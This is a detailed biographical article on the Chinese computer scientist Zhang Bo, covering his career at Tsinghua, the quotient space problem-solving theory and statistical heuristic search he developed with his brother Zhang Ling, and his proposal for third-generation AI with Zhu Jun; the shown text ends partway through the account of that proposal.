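# Zhang Bo (张钹): Tsinghua computer scientist and academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

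## Education, posts and honours

Zhang Bo (张钹, born 1935) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he has worked since 1958. He took up artificial intelligence in 1978, when few people in China worked on it. In 1995 the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him an academician, a lifelong title of high standing in Chinese science. He was the founding head of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018, and is now its honorary head.

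He is known mostly for three ideas. With his younger brother Zhang Ling (张铃), a professor at Anhui University, he developed a mathematical theory of solving one problem at several levels of detail. With Zhu Jun (朱军), a younger Tsinghua researcher, he proposed "third-generation AI", which would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power so that people can understand its outputs and rely on them. He has also argued publicly that people may find intelligent machines hard to control.

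### Schooling and the class of 1956

Zhang's family home is Fuqing, in the coastal province of Fujian, according to Tsinghua University's *张钹院士简介* ("A brief introduction to Academician Zhang Bo"). The main source for his school years is Zhang himself. In September 2026, in his early nineties, he returned to his old school in Fuzhou, the provincial capital, and answered questions in front of the pupils. A local reporter recorded his answers in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程* (张, 2026). In 1950 he sat the entrance examinations of two Fuzhou schools and came first in both, but then switched to a third, Yinghua, because it was better known. He left in 1953 with full marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry. On his university application he put electrical engineering at Tsinghua first and physics at Peking University second, and got his first choice. Zhang was recalling events from more than seventy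 years earlier, and he is the only source for the examination results.

In 1956 the state planned new specialities at Tsinghua, including computing and automatic control. Automatic control is the engineering of systems that measure their own output and correct it, as an autopilot does. Tsinghua formed a new class by taking one student from each of its ten electrical engineering classes, and Zhang was among those selected. He told the pupils in Fuzhou that the university had chosen his new subject and that the choice had affected his whole life. He graduated from the department of automatic control in 1958 and joined the staff the same year.

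### The turn to artificial intelligence

The next twenty years included the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966–1976. Tsinghua University writes in its chronicle of the computer science department that teaching and research stalled in that period, leaving the staff's knowledge far behind the international level. Universities brought back entrance examinations in 1977, and the department's first students under the restored system arrived in March 1978. Zhang changed fields that year, at 42 or 43.

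Artificial intelligence then meant mainly symbolic AI, in which programs store knowledge as explicit symbols, such as logical statements, and reason over them by rules. The rival approach was the neural network, which joins many simple units by connections of varying strength and stores what it learns in those strengths rather than in readable rules. Some years later, *人工智能进展* ("Advances in artificial intelligence"), a survey by the Chinese researchers 石, 许 and 陆, one of them a colleague of Zhang's at Tsinghua, reviewed both approaches. It reported that symbolic methods had produced working expert systems, machine translation and machine vision but no major breakthrough. Neural networks removed the problem of writing knowledge down in symbols but introduced the problem of setting the connection strengths. Zhang went on to work on both approaches.

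Zhang Bo says he left control engineering, which he had taught for two decades, because it had become too mature and he liked questions nobody could yet state clearly. He and Zhang Ling chose AI together, and he remembers that many people saw no future in it. The field did have some official standing, because from 1978 the national science and technology plan listed the "simulation of intelligence" as a main research topic.

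According to 大象财局's press profile *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026) ("Chinese AI, an unbroken Tsinghua bloodline"), Zhang moved from automatic control to the computer department in 1978, named AI and intelligent control as his research direction, and soon afterwards started a course called "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence". There was no textbook, so he compiled and printed the teaching material himself from foreign publications. The profile celebrates Tsinghua and is not a careful history, and its account of the move seems to conflict with the department's own page, Tsinghua University's *Bo ZHANG*, which gives 1958 as the year he joined. The department is probably counting his service from his first day at the university.

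He also started a research group. The University of Hamburg's *Laudatio for Prof. Bo Zhang*, the speech for his honorary doctorate, describes it as the first AI laboratory in China, founded in the late 1970s. A speech of praise is weak evidence for a "first", and Tsinghua's own biographies don't include this claim, but it is fairly safe to say that he was among the first in China to start such a laboratory.

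He was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois in the United States from February 1980 to February 1982. The months come from *Zhang, Bo* (2019), a page of the IDG/McGovern Institute, a brain research institute at Tsinghua University where he also leads a group. From 1979 the computer department sent its better young and mid-career teachers abroad to catch up, and the chronicle lists Zhang first among them. In Illinois he did AI research and continued the work with his brother by airmail.

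### National posts

Zhang sat on the expert group for robots in the 863 Program, a national high-technology programme that the Chinese government began in 1986. Scientists ran much of the programme through small expert groups, one for each theme, which set the research topics, picked the teams and checked their results. The robot group came under the automation field. Tsinghua lists Zhang's membership among his past posts but gives no years. He cannot have joined before 1986, and a 1993 ministry prize for his theory of robot planning suggests that he was active in robotics in the years that followed.

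In *智能机器人的现状及发展* ("The present state and development of intelligent robots"), Zhang wrote that the success of industrial robots had led many people to expect too much of their successors. He said that robots with simple sight, touch and force sensing existed, but that there were no intelligent robots, let alone any in practical use. He started from the British roboticist Michael Brady's definition of robotics as the intelligent connection of perception to action, and drew from it three abilities that an intelligent robot must have: sensing its surroundings, acting on them, and thinking, by which he meant linking the sensing to the acting.

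His second national role was at the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems, which he helped to build at Tsinghua. A state key laboratory is a research centre, usually inside a university, that the central government supports and periodically inspects and that is open to outside researchers. According to Tsinghua University's *Key Laboratory of Intelligence Technology and System*, the laboratory dates from July 1987, passed its national acceptance review in February 1990 and then opened to outside researchers. Expert panels of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, evaluated it three times between 1990 and 2003 and gave it the top grade each time.

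Zhang directed the laboratory until 1996. Tsinghua University's *ZHANG Bo* gives the starting year as 1990, and the Hamburg speech gives it as 1991. The earlier year is preferable because it fits the acceptance review and comes from the university that housed the laboratory. The laboratory won a collective "Golden Bull" award in October 1994, and the State Science and Technology Commission, the ministry-level body then in charge of research policy, gave Zhang a personal one.

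Zhang was elected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1995. The Academy runs its own research institutes, but it also elects individual scientists as academicians wherever they work, and Zhang stayed at Tsinghua. There he served at different times as deputy head of the committee that oversees degrees and as chair of the academic committee of the School of Information Science and Technology.

Outside the university, he was deputy head of the robotics committee of the Chinese Association of Automation, head of its intelligent control committee, and a deputy editor of the *Chinese Journal of Computers* (计算机学报). Tsinghua gives no years for these posts either. According to Tsinghua, he was later a technical adviser to Microsoft Research Asia (from 1997), a technical adviser to the government of Fujian, his home province (from 2005), and vice president of the China Cognitive Science Federation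 (from 2010). The 1997 date looks a year early, since Microsoft opened the Beijing laboratory in 1998.

Zhang had supervised more than 70 PhD students by the time he received the Hamburg doctorate in 2011. The university noted that many of them had become professors or taken senior jobs at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Baidu.

### The Institute for Artificial Intelligence

Tsinghua announced the institute on 28 June 2018 at a symposium it held with Google in Beijing. Zhang, by then in his eighties, became dean. Andrew Yao (姚期智), the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, became head of its academic committee. The institute was meant to focus on basic theory. Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018) quotes the university's president, Qiu Yong, as arguing that AI still lacked a theoretical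 framework and that universities were the natural place to look for one. The institute was also meant to bring other Tsinghua departments into AI research and to work with companies, including Google, Tencent and the search company Sogou, on core algorithms and new kinds of hardware.

Reports of the launch differ on the role of Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI. Boynton (2018) writes in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* that Dean was supporting the new institute through a committee role. Synced reported on the day that he joined a university-wide advisory committee on computer science, which is separate from the institute. Boynton adds that Tsinghua, although the strongest Chinese university in AI research, was not the first to set up a specialist institute.

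Zhang has since become honorary director, but the exact date of the change is unclear. Tsinghua University's biography calls him director and lists a 2019 prize, so he still held the post in that year or later. He was honorary director by 18 October 2024. Du, who wrote the script for a film about him by the state broadcaster CGTN, gives the 89-year-old Zhang that title. An undated speaker's biography from the World Robot Conference repeats the Tsinghua text almost word for word with "Honorary" added. It is unclear who succeeded him as director, as neither source names a successor.

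Andrew Yao leads Tsinghua's College of AI, which is separate from Zhang's institute but has a similar name, so he is easily mistaken for Zhang's successor. According to Tsinghua University's *The establishment of the College of AI*, the college was established in April 2024 to do research and train students.

### Honours

The table gives his main honours in date order. For the four Chinese government prizes, the last column gives the title of the work as Tsinghua lists it.

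| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | ICL European Artificial Intelligence Prize | ICL | Not stated |
| 1987 | Science and Technology Progress Award, first class | Ministry of Education | Theory of Heuristic Search |
| 1991 | Science and Technology Progress Award, second class | Ministry of Education | Theory and Applications of Spatial (Motion) Planning |
| 1993 | Science and Technology Progress Award, first class | Ministry of Electronic Industry | Theory of Robotic Planning and its Control Technique |
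| 1995 | National Natural Science Award, third class | Chinese state | Theory and Application of Hierarchical Problem Solving in Artificial Intelligence |
| 2011 | Honorary Doctor of Natural Sciences | University of Hamburg | Research and teaching as a whole; cooperation with Hamburg |
| 2014 | Lifetime achievement award | China Computer Federation | Career as a whole |
| 2019 | Wu Wenjun AI award, highest achievement | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | Not stated |

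The earliest prize is the least well documented. ICL was presumably the British computer maker International Computers Limited, and the University of Hamburg dates the prize to 1984. The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in Pisa that September. Its proceedings, listed in full in dblp's *6th ECAI 1984*, include a paper by Zhang Ling and Zhang Bo on heuristic search, which uses estimates of which possibilities are promising to guide the search for a solution. The prize was probably connected with the paper or the conference, though the listing has nothing about prizes.

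Tsinghua's Chinese biography lists the two education prizes under the State Education Commission, and its English page uses the commission's later name, the Ministry of Education. All four government prizes were for work on search, planning and problem solving, most of it done with Zhang Ling. The National Natural Science Award is the most important because it is a state prize for basic research and the others are ministry prizes, but Zhang's was third class. The Chinese biography also lists undated prizes, including a third-class National Science and Technology Progress Award, a first-class prize from the state commission for defence science and industry, and several for his books. Zhang was named an outstanding teacher of the city of Beijing in 1991, according to the same biography. This may be the "top award for excellent teachers in China" mentioned in the Hamburg speech, with its name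 exaggerated in translation.

Hamburg gave Zhang its doctorate partly because he had advised its computer scientists and psychologists on systems that combine several kinds of input, such as images and speech, and had brought Tsinghua's leading people into the joint work. In the speech, Hamburg also praised his research on neural networks in the 1990s. The usual way to train a network is to fix its layout and then adjust the connection strengths a little at a time to reduce the error. Zhang's method instead used the training examples to determine the layout. It treated the examples as points in space, looked for a set of regions that covered the points of each class, and built the network's connections from those regions. Hamburg called the resulting algorithms greatly superior in several respects to purely step-by-step training. However, deep learning, which came to dominate AI soon after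 the speech, trains its networks step by step.

The last two honours came from Chinese professional societies. The China Computer Federation began its lifetime award in 2010 and requires outstanding contributions to computing, more than 40 years of work and an age above 70 (CCF, 2022). Zhang had been at Tsinghua for 56 years when he received it. The Wu Wenjun award is named after a pioneer of AI in China who was honorary president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. The association set up the award in 2011, and its top prize was the highest achievement award, which the association has since renamed. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU academician wins AI sector's highest national honor* (2025) ranks it as China's highest honour in the field, though the university was reporting a win by one of its own professors and had good reason to rate the prize highly.

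## Work with Zhang Ling on solving problems at several levels of detail

Zhang Ling (张铃), Zhang Bo's brother and long-time co-author, left the same Fuzhou school in 1955, two years after him, and became head of the artificial intelligence institute at Anhui University. 张 reports that international phone calls were expensive while Zhang Bo was in Illinois, and that a letter and its reply took 20 days by air. At that pace, the brothers could complete about 36 exchanges in two years. They wrote in small characters on thin paper to save on postage.

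Their first joint papers, from 1983 onwards, were about searching for a solution among many possibilities. They later developed a more general theory, which Y. Zhang and colleagues, who have extended it, say was first published in 1990. The brothers set it out at length in a 1992 book, *Theory and Applications of Problem Solving*. This section starts with the theory because the search method is easier to follow as a case of it.

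### Quotient space theory

People planning a long journey usually choose the cities first and the streets later. According to *A Study of Granular Computing* (王, 2005), the brothers started from this ability to view a problem coarsely or finely and switch effortlessly between the two, and regarded it as a strength of human problem solving. They wanted to describe it mathematically in a form a machine could use.

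In the theory, a problem has three parts, written (X, f, T). X is the domain, the set of elements the problem is about, such as all the places where a robot could stand. The attributes, f, are the properties of each element, such as whether a place is free or blocked. T is the structure, the relations between elements, such as which places are next to each other. In the brothers' main version, T is a topology, a mathematical description of which sets of elements are connected.

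To make the problem coarser, one chooses an equivalence relation R on X. This is a rule for treating elements as "the same" that meets three conditions:

- every element is the same as itself;
- if x is the same as y, then y is the same as x;
- if x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z.

Such a rule puts each element of X in exactly one group. The group containing x is written [x], and the groups become the elements of a new, smaller domain [X]. The new problem also needs attributes [f], which summarise the properties of each group's members, and a structure [T], inherited from the original problem. If T specifies which places are adjacent, two groups are adjacent in [T] when some member of one is adjacent to some member of the other. The result, ([X], [f], [T]), is a quotient space, a simplified version of the original problem.

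Whether this helps depends on what an answer to the coarse problem reveals about the fine one. Suppose that solving the problem means getting from a to b through connected elements. Wei and Wang (2022), in *Research on Granular Conversion Computing in Algebraic Quotient Space*, state the basic rule that if the original problem has a solution, so does the coarse one. It follows that if the coarse problem has no solution, neither does the original. To prove the rule, we replace each element on a fine route with its group. This gives a coarse route from [a] to [b], because neighbouring elements are either in the same group or in two adjoining groups. The rule holds for any choice of groups, as long as the coarse structure comes from the fine one in the way just described.

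A coarse solution guarantees a fine one if every group is connected, meaning that any member can be reached from any other without leaving the group. The fine route can then enter each group on the coarse route, cross it and leave for the next. Without this condition, there may be no fine route even when there is a coarse one. The brothers called this rule the truth-preserving principle and the previous one the falsity-preserving principle. Both are about whether a solution exists, so the shortest coarse route may not lead to the shortest fine route.

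### An illustration: 64 cells in 8 rooms

The following example does not come from the brothers' papers. A robot has to cross a floor of 8 by 8 cells, and it can step between cells that share an edge unless a wall separates them. The floor has eight rooms, each four cells wide and two deep. Rooms 1 to 4 run down the left side and rooms 5 to 8 down the right. Each room has a doorway to the next one on its side, and two more doorways join room 1 to room 5 and room 3 to room 7. The robot starts in room 1, and its goal is in room 3.

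A cell-by-cell search may have to examine all 64 cells. A two-level search first examines at most 8 rooms and finds the route 1–2–3, then looks for a path inside those three rooms, which have 24 cells. It takes at most 32 steps instead of 64.

Now suppose the goal is in room 4 and the only doorway into it, from room 3, is locked. The two-level search examines the seven other rooms and stops, because if there is no route through the rooms, there is none through the cells. A cell-by-cell search would have to visit all 56 cells outside room 4 before giving up.

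The coarse "yes" is less reliable. Suppose that doorway is unlocked, the goal is back in room 3, and a wall across the middle of room 2 separates its doorways to rooms 1 and 3. The map of rooms still shows the route 1–2–3, but the robot's planner searches the 8 cells of room 1 and 4 cells of room 2 before it reaches the wall. Room 2 is no longer connected, so the condition for carrying a solution down fails. Splitting room 2 into two groups, which makes nine groups in total, and searching again gives the detour 1–5–6–7–3, with 40 cells to search.

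| Case | Cells only, at most | Two levels, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Route from room 1 to room 3 | 64 | 8 + 24 = 32 |
| Room 4 locked | 56 | 7 |
| Wall across room 2 | 64 | 8 + 12 + 9 + 40 = 69 |

With a badly chosen grouping, then, the two-level search can take more work than the plain one.

The reduction in work is modest here because there are only 64 cells. It grows quickly where the possibilities multiply at every step. If each step offers three choices and a solution is 12 steps long, there are 3¹², or 531,441, sequences to consider. If the coarse level supplies three correct intermediate goals, the problem becomes four searches of three steps each, with 4 × 27 = 108 sequences. Doubling the length then only doubles the work. *商拓扑结构变化的信息分析模型* ("An information analysis model for changing quotient topologies"), a later Chinese paper, describes this effect when it claims that the theory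 can at best reduce exponential complexity to linear. The qualification "at best" is needed because the reduction depends on the intermediate goals being right.

### Statistical heuristic search

The brothers' search papers address this difficulty of choosing the right part of a problem before examining it in detail. The standard method of the time was A*, which keeps a list of unexplored positions and always opens the one with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, surveyed results linking the precision of these estimates to the average amount of search. With poor estimates, many wrong positions look as good as the right ones, and the number that A* opens can grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

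A* evaluates one position at a time, whereas the brothers proposed evaluating whole branches. They first published the idea in *The Statistical Inference Method in Heuristic Search Techniques* (1983). Their analysis used an idealised search space, a tree in which every position leads to exactly m others and the goal lies N levels down. Only one of the m subtrees below the starting point contains the goal. In the terms of the later theory, each subtree is a group, and the task at the coarse level is to pick the right one.

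*The comparison between the statistical heuristic search and A* (Zhang and Zhang, 1989) describes how the algorithm, called SA, makes this choice. SA opens some positions in each subtree and treats the estimates found there as random samples. Samples from the subtree with the goal should differ on average from samples from the others. SA checks for this difference with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each sample, the test compares how likely the data would be if the subtree contained the goal with how likely they would be if it did not. SA accepts the subtree if the ratio rises above an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another sample. The test needs few samples for clear cases and more for doubtful ones. After accepting a subtree, SA continues the search inside it.

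*A New Heuristic Search Technique* (Zhang and Zhang, 1985) contains the main result. On the idealised tree, SA finds the goal with probability one, and the average work is of the order of N ln N, where N is the number of choices needed to reach the goal and ln is the natural logarithm. A rough argument explains the formula. To keep the chance of any mistake along the way small, the error rate of each test has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. The number of samples in Wald's test grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so each of the N choices takes about ln N samples. For a tree with three branches at every position and a goal 20 levels down, there are about 3.5 billion positions at the goal's level, while N ln N is about 60. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which can be large if the estimates are poor.

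The brothers also published a more cautious variant in *A Weighted Technique in Heuristic Search* (1985). It penalizes the scores of positions in an unpromising subtree instead of discarding the subtree, so the search concentrates elsewhere. They proved that on trees where A* may need exponential time, this version finds the goal in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of N.

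These results need strong assumptions. In *Statistical Heuristic Search* (1987), the brothers wrote that a search can be regarded as random sampling only "under certain hypothesis". The estimates have to behave like random samples, and their distribution must differ between the right subtree and the wrong ones. If the estimates are equally misleading everywhere, more sampling will not help. Real problems also rarely have the form of a uniform tree with one goal. The proofs therefore do not show that SA removes exponential growth from search problems in general.

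The published criticism concentrated on the statistics. Weixiong Zhang (1989), in *NSA algorithm and its computational complexity*, set out to overcome what he called the limitations of the brothers' model by using nonparametric tests, which do not assume a particular distribution. *Heuristic tree search with nonparametric statistical inference methods* (1991) explicitly objects that the existing methods assumed the searcher knows the distribution and its parameters precisely, which may not be true in practice. The nonparametric method needs only a limit on how often the estimates are badly wrong. Its average work is of the order of N(log N)², slightly more than for SA. The objection is fair, but it does not undermine the central idea, since the critics kept the same tree and the same plan of testing subtrees and still avoided exponential growth.

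The brothers do not seem to have answered this objection directly. *Why SA Can Beat the Exponential Explosion in Heuristic Search* (1990) comes closest to a reply. It argues that the gain comes from using information about whole subtrees, and examines how to extract that information from the estimates at single positions. This explains why the method works when its assumptions hold, but that was not what the critics had questioned.

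Some Chinese press accounts say that a 1984 paper by the brothers was the first AI paper by Chinese scholars in a leading international journal. The bibliographic record does not support this claim as worded, because the 1984 paper appeared in the proceedings of the European conference in Pisa, not in a journal. Their journal paper on SA came out in the first issue of 1985 of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal. The press accounts may have confused the two papers. The 1984 paper was also not the brothers' first abroad, since they had published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1983. Showing that the 1985 paper was a first would require ruling out every earlier journal paper by a Chinese researcher, including those written with foreign colleagues, and nobody appears to have done so. 张 credits the brothers with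 several international "firsts" but names no paper.

### Robot planning and neural networks

The theory was well suited to robot motion planning, which involves working out whether a robot can get from one position to another through a connected set of positions. For a long, flat robot on a factory floor, a position consists of a location and a direction. A planner can first group positions by location alone. If there is no route between the locations, the robot cannot get through, and the planner can skip the harder search that includes direction. If there is a route, the robot may still get stuck. In a narrow corridor, it might fit facing forwards or backwards but have no room to turn between the two. The positions grouped at that location are then in two separate pieces, like the room with the wall. Tsinghua University lists robot task and motion planning among the theory's successful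 applications.

Wei and Wang cite a 2018 robotics paper on "quotient-space motion planning", presented at a conference by Orthey, Escande and Yoshida, as an application of the theory. The paper uses the same mathematics, but this does not establish that the brothers influenced it, since quotient spaces are a standard tool in topology and much older than the brothers' work.

In the 1990s the brothers and their co-authors also published a series of papers on neural networks. In two of them, from 1992 and 1995, they worked out how networks of probabilistic logic neurons behave and how much effort it takes to train them. Each neuron looks up its output in a small table rather than adding up weighted inputs. The table has an entry for every pattern of zeros and ones the neuron can receive. Each entry is 0, 1 or undefined, and for an undefined entry the neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. Training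 gradually replaces the undefined entries with 0s and 1s.

Another 1995 paper, on networks in which units feed their outputs back to themselves, treated the choice of connection strengths as a problem in mathematical programming, which means finding the best values under given constraints. A 1999 paper described the classic artificial neuron geometrically. This neuron switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If all the inputs lie on a sphere, the ones that switch it on form a round cap. Such caps can serve as the regions in the covering method that the University of Hamburg praised.

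### Use and criticism in granular computing

Quotient space theory is now part of granular computing, the study of reasoning with groups of elements, or granules, at several levels of detail. The theory is older than the field's name. 王 traces the idea of granular computing to a 1979 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy mathematics, and the term to T. Y. Lin in 1997. The field is still a loose collection of approaches, and *Human inspired granular computing*, a review, notes that it has no generally accepted definition and places the brothers' work among those that treat it as a way of solving problems.

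The closest rival theory is rough set theory, which also groups indistinguishable elements together. According to 王, the main difference is the structure T. Rough set theory treats the domain as a plain collection of points, while the brothers also track how the points relate to each other and how those relations change between levels. Tracking these relations makes the brothers' theory suitable for routes and plans.

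Chinese researchers rate the theory highly. Sun, Wang and Zhang (2017), in *A Study of Congruence Structure in Algebraic Quotient Space*, call it one of the most important models in granular computing, and 李, 王 and colleagues (2021), in *基于粒计算的多粒度数据分析方法综述* ("A review of multi-granularity data analysis methods based on granular computing"), count it among five common and effective methods. Wei and Wang list uses in image processing, data analysis and the diagnosis of machine faults. Nine of the ten application papers they cite have authors with Chinese names, the exception being the one on robot motion. The sample is small and comes from a single article, but it suggests the theory has had much more influence in China than elsewhere.

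Some of the criticism is about combining two coarse versions of a problem into a more detailed one. Wang and Yang (2013), in *A Comparative Study of Quotient Space Model with Two Structures*, found that with topological structures the combination differs from the quotient space one gets by grouping the original elements directly. It can contain connections that the direct grouping lacks, so one has to check a solution found in it against the original problem.

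Combination works better when the structure is an arithmetical operation, such as addition, but fewer groupings are then possible. Sun and colleagues point out that an ordinary equivalence relation is no longer enough, because the groups have to fit the operation. Odd and even numbers fit addition, since the sum of two odd numbers is always even, but "small" and "large" numbers do not, since the sum of two small numbers may be small or large. For groups that fit, Wei and Wang offer a rule for combining coarse solutions. Their example is to find each number x from 0 to 7 for which 1 + x and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Grouping by odd and even shows that x is odd, and grouping by the remainder after division by 3 shows that x is 1, 4 or 7. The solutions are 1 and 7, the numbers that meet both conditions. However, the proof assumes that the two coarse solutions have an element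 in common, which is not always true.

The hardest practical question is how to choose the groups, and the theory has no general method for doing so. The brothers acknowledged this in their later English book, *Quotient Space Based Problem Solving*. In the chapter *The Expansion of Quotient Space Theory*, they wrote that constructing a precise quotient space depends on the problem, and proposed using a series of quotient spaces that approximate the precise one. They also relaxed the definition of a group to allow similarity relations, in which x may resemble y and y may resemble z although x does not resemble z. Such groups can overlap, which suits many real categories better than sharp divisions do.

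## Work with Zhu Jun and the proposal for third-generation AI

Zhang's main collaborator in later years was his former student Zhu Jun (朱军), who is 48 years younger. Zhu was born in 1983 and took all his degrees at Tsinghua. In *Short Biography*, he names Zhang as his doctoral adviser. Zhu completed his thesis in 2009, and it won a China Computer Federation award. As a student he spent about three years at Microsoft Research Asia. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University with the machine-learning researcher Eric Xing, and returned to Tsinghua in September 2011.

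In August 2021 Zhu was director of the basic theory centre in Zhang's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence's *Jun Zhu* (2021). A Tsinghua University speaker biography (2026) lists him as Bosch AI Professor in the computer science department and associate dean of the Wuqiong (AI) College. His team developed Vidu, a large model that generates video.

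### Joint papers on machine learning

Zhang and Zhu were publishing together by 2006, before Zhu had his master's degree. Their first papers, written with researchers at Microsoft, were about extracting the name, picture, price and description of every product from online shopping pages. Existing programs first found the part of the page about each product and then labelled the details inside it. Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2006) proposed doing both at once in *Simultaneous Record Detection and Attribute Labeling in Web Data Extraction*.

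In *Dynamic Hierarchical Markov Random Fields for Integrated Web Data Extraction*, Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2008) describe two problems with extracting web data in two separate stages. A mistake in the first stage carries over to the second. The first stage also has to find the products without knowing which pieces of text are names or prices, which a human reader would use as evidence. The alternative is structured prediction, which labels many connected items together so that a decision about one can influence the others.

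Their program represents a page as a tree. The root is the whole page, the branches are regions of it, and the leaves are single items such as a picture or a price. The program looks for the most probable set of labels for the whole tree. Sometimes the tree is wrong, for example when it groups the price of one product with the picture of another, so the final version of the method works out the most probable tree and labels at the same time. In tests on product pages, joint labelling did significantly better at both tasks than the two-stage approach, and the adjustable tree avoided some of the grouping errors.

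The tree of regions resembles the coarse and fine versions of a problem in quotient space theory. But the program learns from examples how much weight to give each clue, while in the brothers' theory the coarse version follows from the fine one by a rule.

*Laplace Maximum Margin Markov Networks* (Zhu, Xing and Zhang, 2008) presented a method that learns a probability distribution over many rules for assigning labels and combines their predictions, whereas earlier techniques chose a single best rule. The method favours rules that use few input features. It outperformed competing methods on artificial data and on recognising characters in scanned text.

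Zhu was the first author of all these papers, and Zhang was probably mainly an adviser. Still, the papers mark a change of direction for Zhang's group. Tsinghua University's page about Zhang lists machine learning as one of his three fields, and the only work it mentions under that heading is structured prediction.

### Two generations and their faults

Su Hang, born in 1985, was the third author of the 2020 paper on third-generation AI, with Zhang and Zhu. He received his doctorate from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2014 and was an associate professor at Tsinghua by 2020. He works on computer vision, especially robust and interpretable algorithms.

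In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) divide the history of AI into two generations and propose a third. The paper is a review that draws on earlier experiments, many of them the team's own, and reports no new ones. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023) published an English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*.

A press account dates Zhang's use of the term to 2015, but no document from that year seems to confirm it. The earliest traceable uses are from 2020. They are in the paper, which the journal received on 6 July, and in an interview by 周, a reporter for the Shanghai news outlet Knews, about that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Zhang was already looking beyond deep learning in 2017, when he published an article on AI in the "post-deep learning era", but he used a different name, at least in the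 title. He and his co-authors write that researchers were finding serious faults in deep learning by 2014. The 2015 date may come from confusing the start of this criticism with the start of the term.

The first generation is symbolic AI, built from knowledge, algorithms and computing power. The paper's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its knowledge came from 700,000 master games, a large collection of endgames, and practice against masters. Its engineers adjusted 6,000 settings during that practice. Its algorithm skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, and its computer checked 200 million positions a second.

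People can follow the reasoning of such a program because its symbols each have a meaning and combine in orderly ways. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while most human decisions rest on incomplete information, which symbolic AI was far from handling. People also had to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and the authors compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

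The second generation replaces knowledge with data. Its core is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Training starts from a large family F of possible functions and looks for the one that makes the smallest average error on the examples:

f* = argmin over f in F of E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is the right answer, ℓ measures the error, and E is the average over the data. The function f* approaches the true one as the number of examples grows, provided that three conditions hold:

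- the choice of F and ℓ does not depend on the data;
- the number of examples is very large;
- the examples are complete and free of noise.

By 2015 a Microsoft deep-learning network had an error rate of 3.57% on a standard image-recognition test, against 5.1% for people. The authors trace the weaknesses of deep learning partly to real data, which are never complete or free of noise.

Their main example comes from their own team. The image-recognition network Inception v3 classified a photograph of the Alps correctly with 94.39% confidence. After they changed the photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence. A user could not have caught the error from the confidence score.

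A second experiment suggests a cause. In another network, one unit that helped to identify birds responded to a small patch of the bird's head. It responded just as strongly to deceptive images of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar patch, and the network classified those as birds too. The network had learned a pattern that often appears with birds without learning what a bird is. Single cases like these prove that the fault exists but do not measure how often it matters in ordinary use.

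Zhang, Zhu and Su conclude that each of the first two generations of AI imitates only one side of the human mind. Symbolic AI imitates deliberate reasoning, and neural networks imitate the processing of sights and sounds. The third generation would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to make AI explainable and robust. The three researchers consider this combination the path that AI has to take. Their evidence makes it reasonable to try, but does not rule out that a much improved version of either earlier approach could succeed alone.

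### Three designs

The first design is modelled on the brain and has two linked spaces. One handles perception and represents each image or sound as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The other uses symbols to handle knowledge and reasoning. Linking them is the hard part. In symbolic AI, a programmer decides that the symbol "dog" stands for dogs, and nothing inside the machine connects the symbol to the animal. This is called the symbol grounding problem. The authors want the machine to build the symbol from what it senses, by learning to recognise legs, heads and tails and combining them into a dog.

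The team had started on this by training a six-layer network on pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds against simple backgrounds, with a penalty that forced the network to use only the most telling features. Some output units came to respond to the outline of a face, a car, an elephant or a bird. However, the network recognised only whole objects, whereas the design requires dividing them into parts and smaller parts.

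On the symbolic side, the authors cite Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to 200 million printed pages, automatically converted much of it into a searchable form, and used up to a hundred reasoning methods to score and rank possible answers. It could therefore reason with uncertain knowledge that nobody had entered by hand. But Watson worked on text, so it did not solve the problem of linking symbols to perception.

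Some everyday concepts, such as eating and sleeping, also require experience. The authors propose teaching these through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. They point out that its successes came mostly in games with clear rules and easily obtained data, and its performance often drops sharply when information is incomplete.

They acknowledge that the whole design is uncertain and that scientists know little about how the brain works. They cannot say whether the meanings a machine acquired in this way would match human ones, or whether such a machine could be conscious.

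The second design does everything in a single vector space, which makes the best use of computers. Knowledge mostly exists as text, so words have to become vectors as well. One common method gives each word w a vector v(w), gives each word c that may appear near it a vector v(c), and assumes that

p(c | w) = exp(v(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(v(c′) · v(w))

The left side is the probability of finding c near w, and the sum runs over all possible neighbours c′. The product v(c) · v(w) is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Training adjusts the vectors until the pairs found in real text get high probabilities. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "tea" and "coffee", end up with similar vectors. The authors call this space "quasi-semantic" because converting words to vectors keeps some of their meaning but loses much of it.

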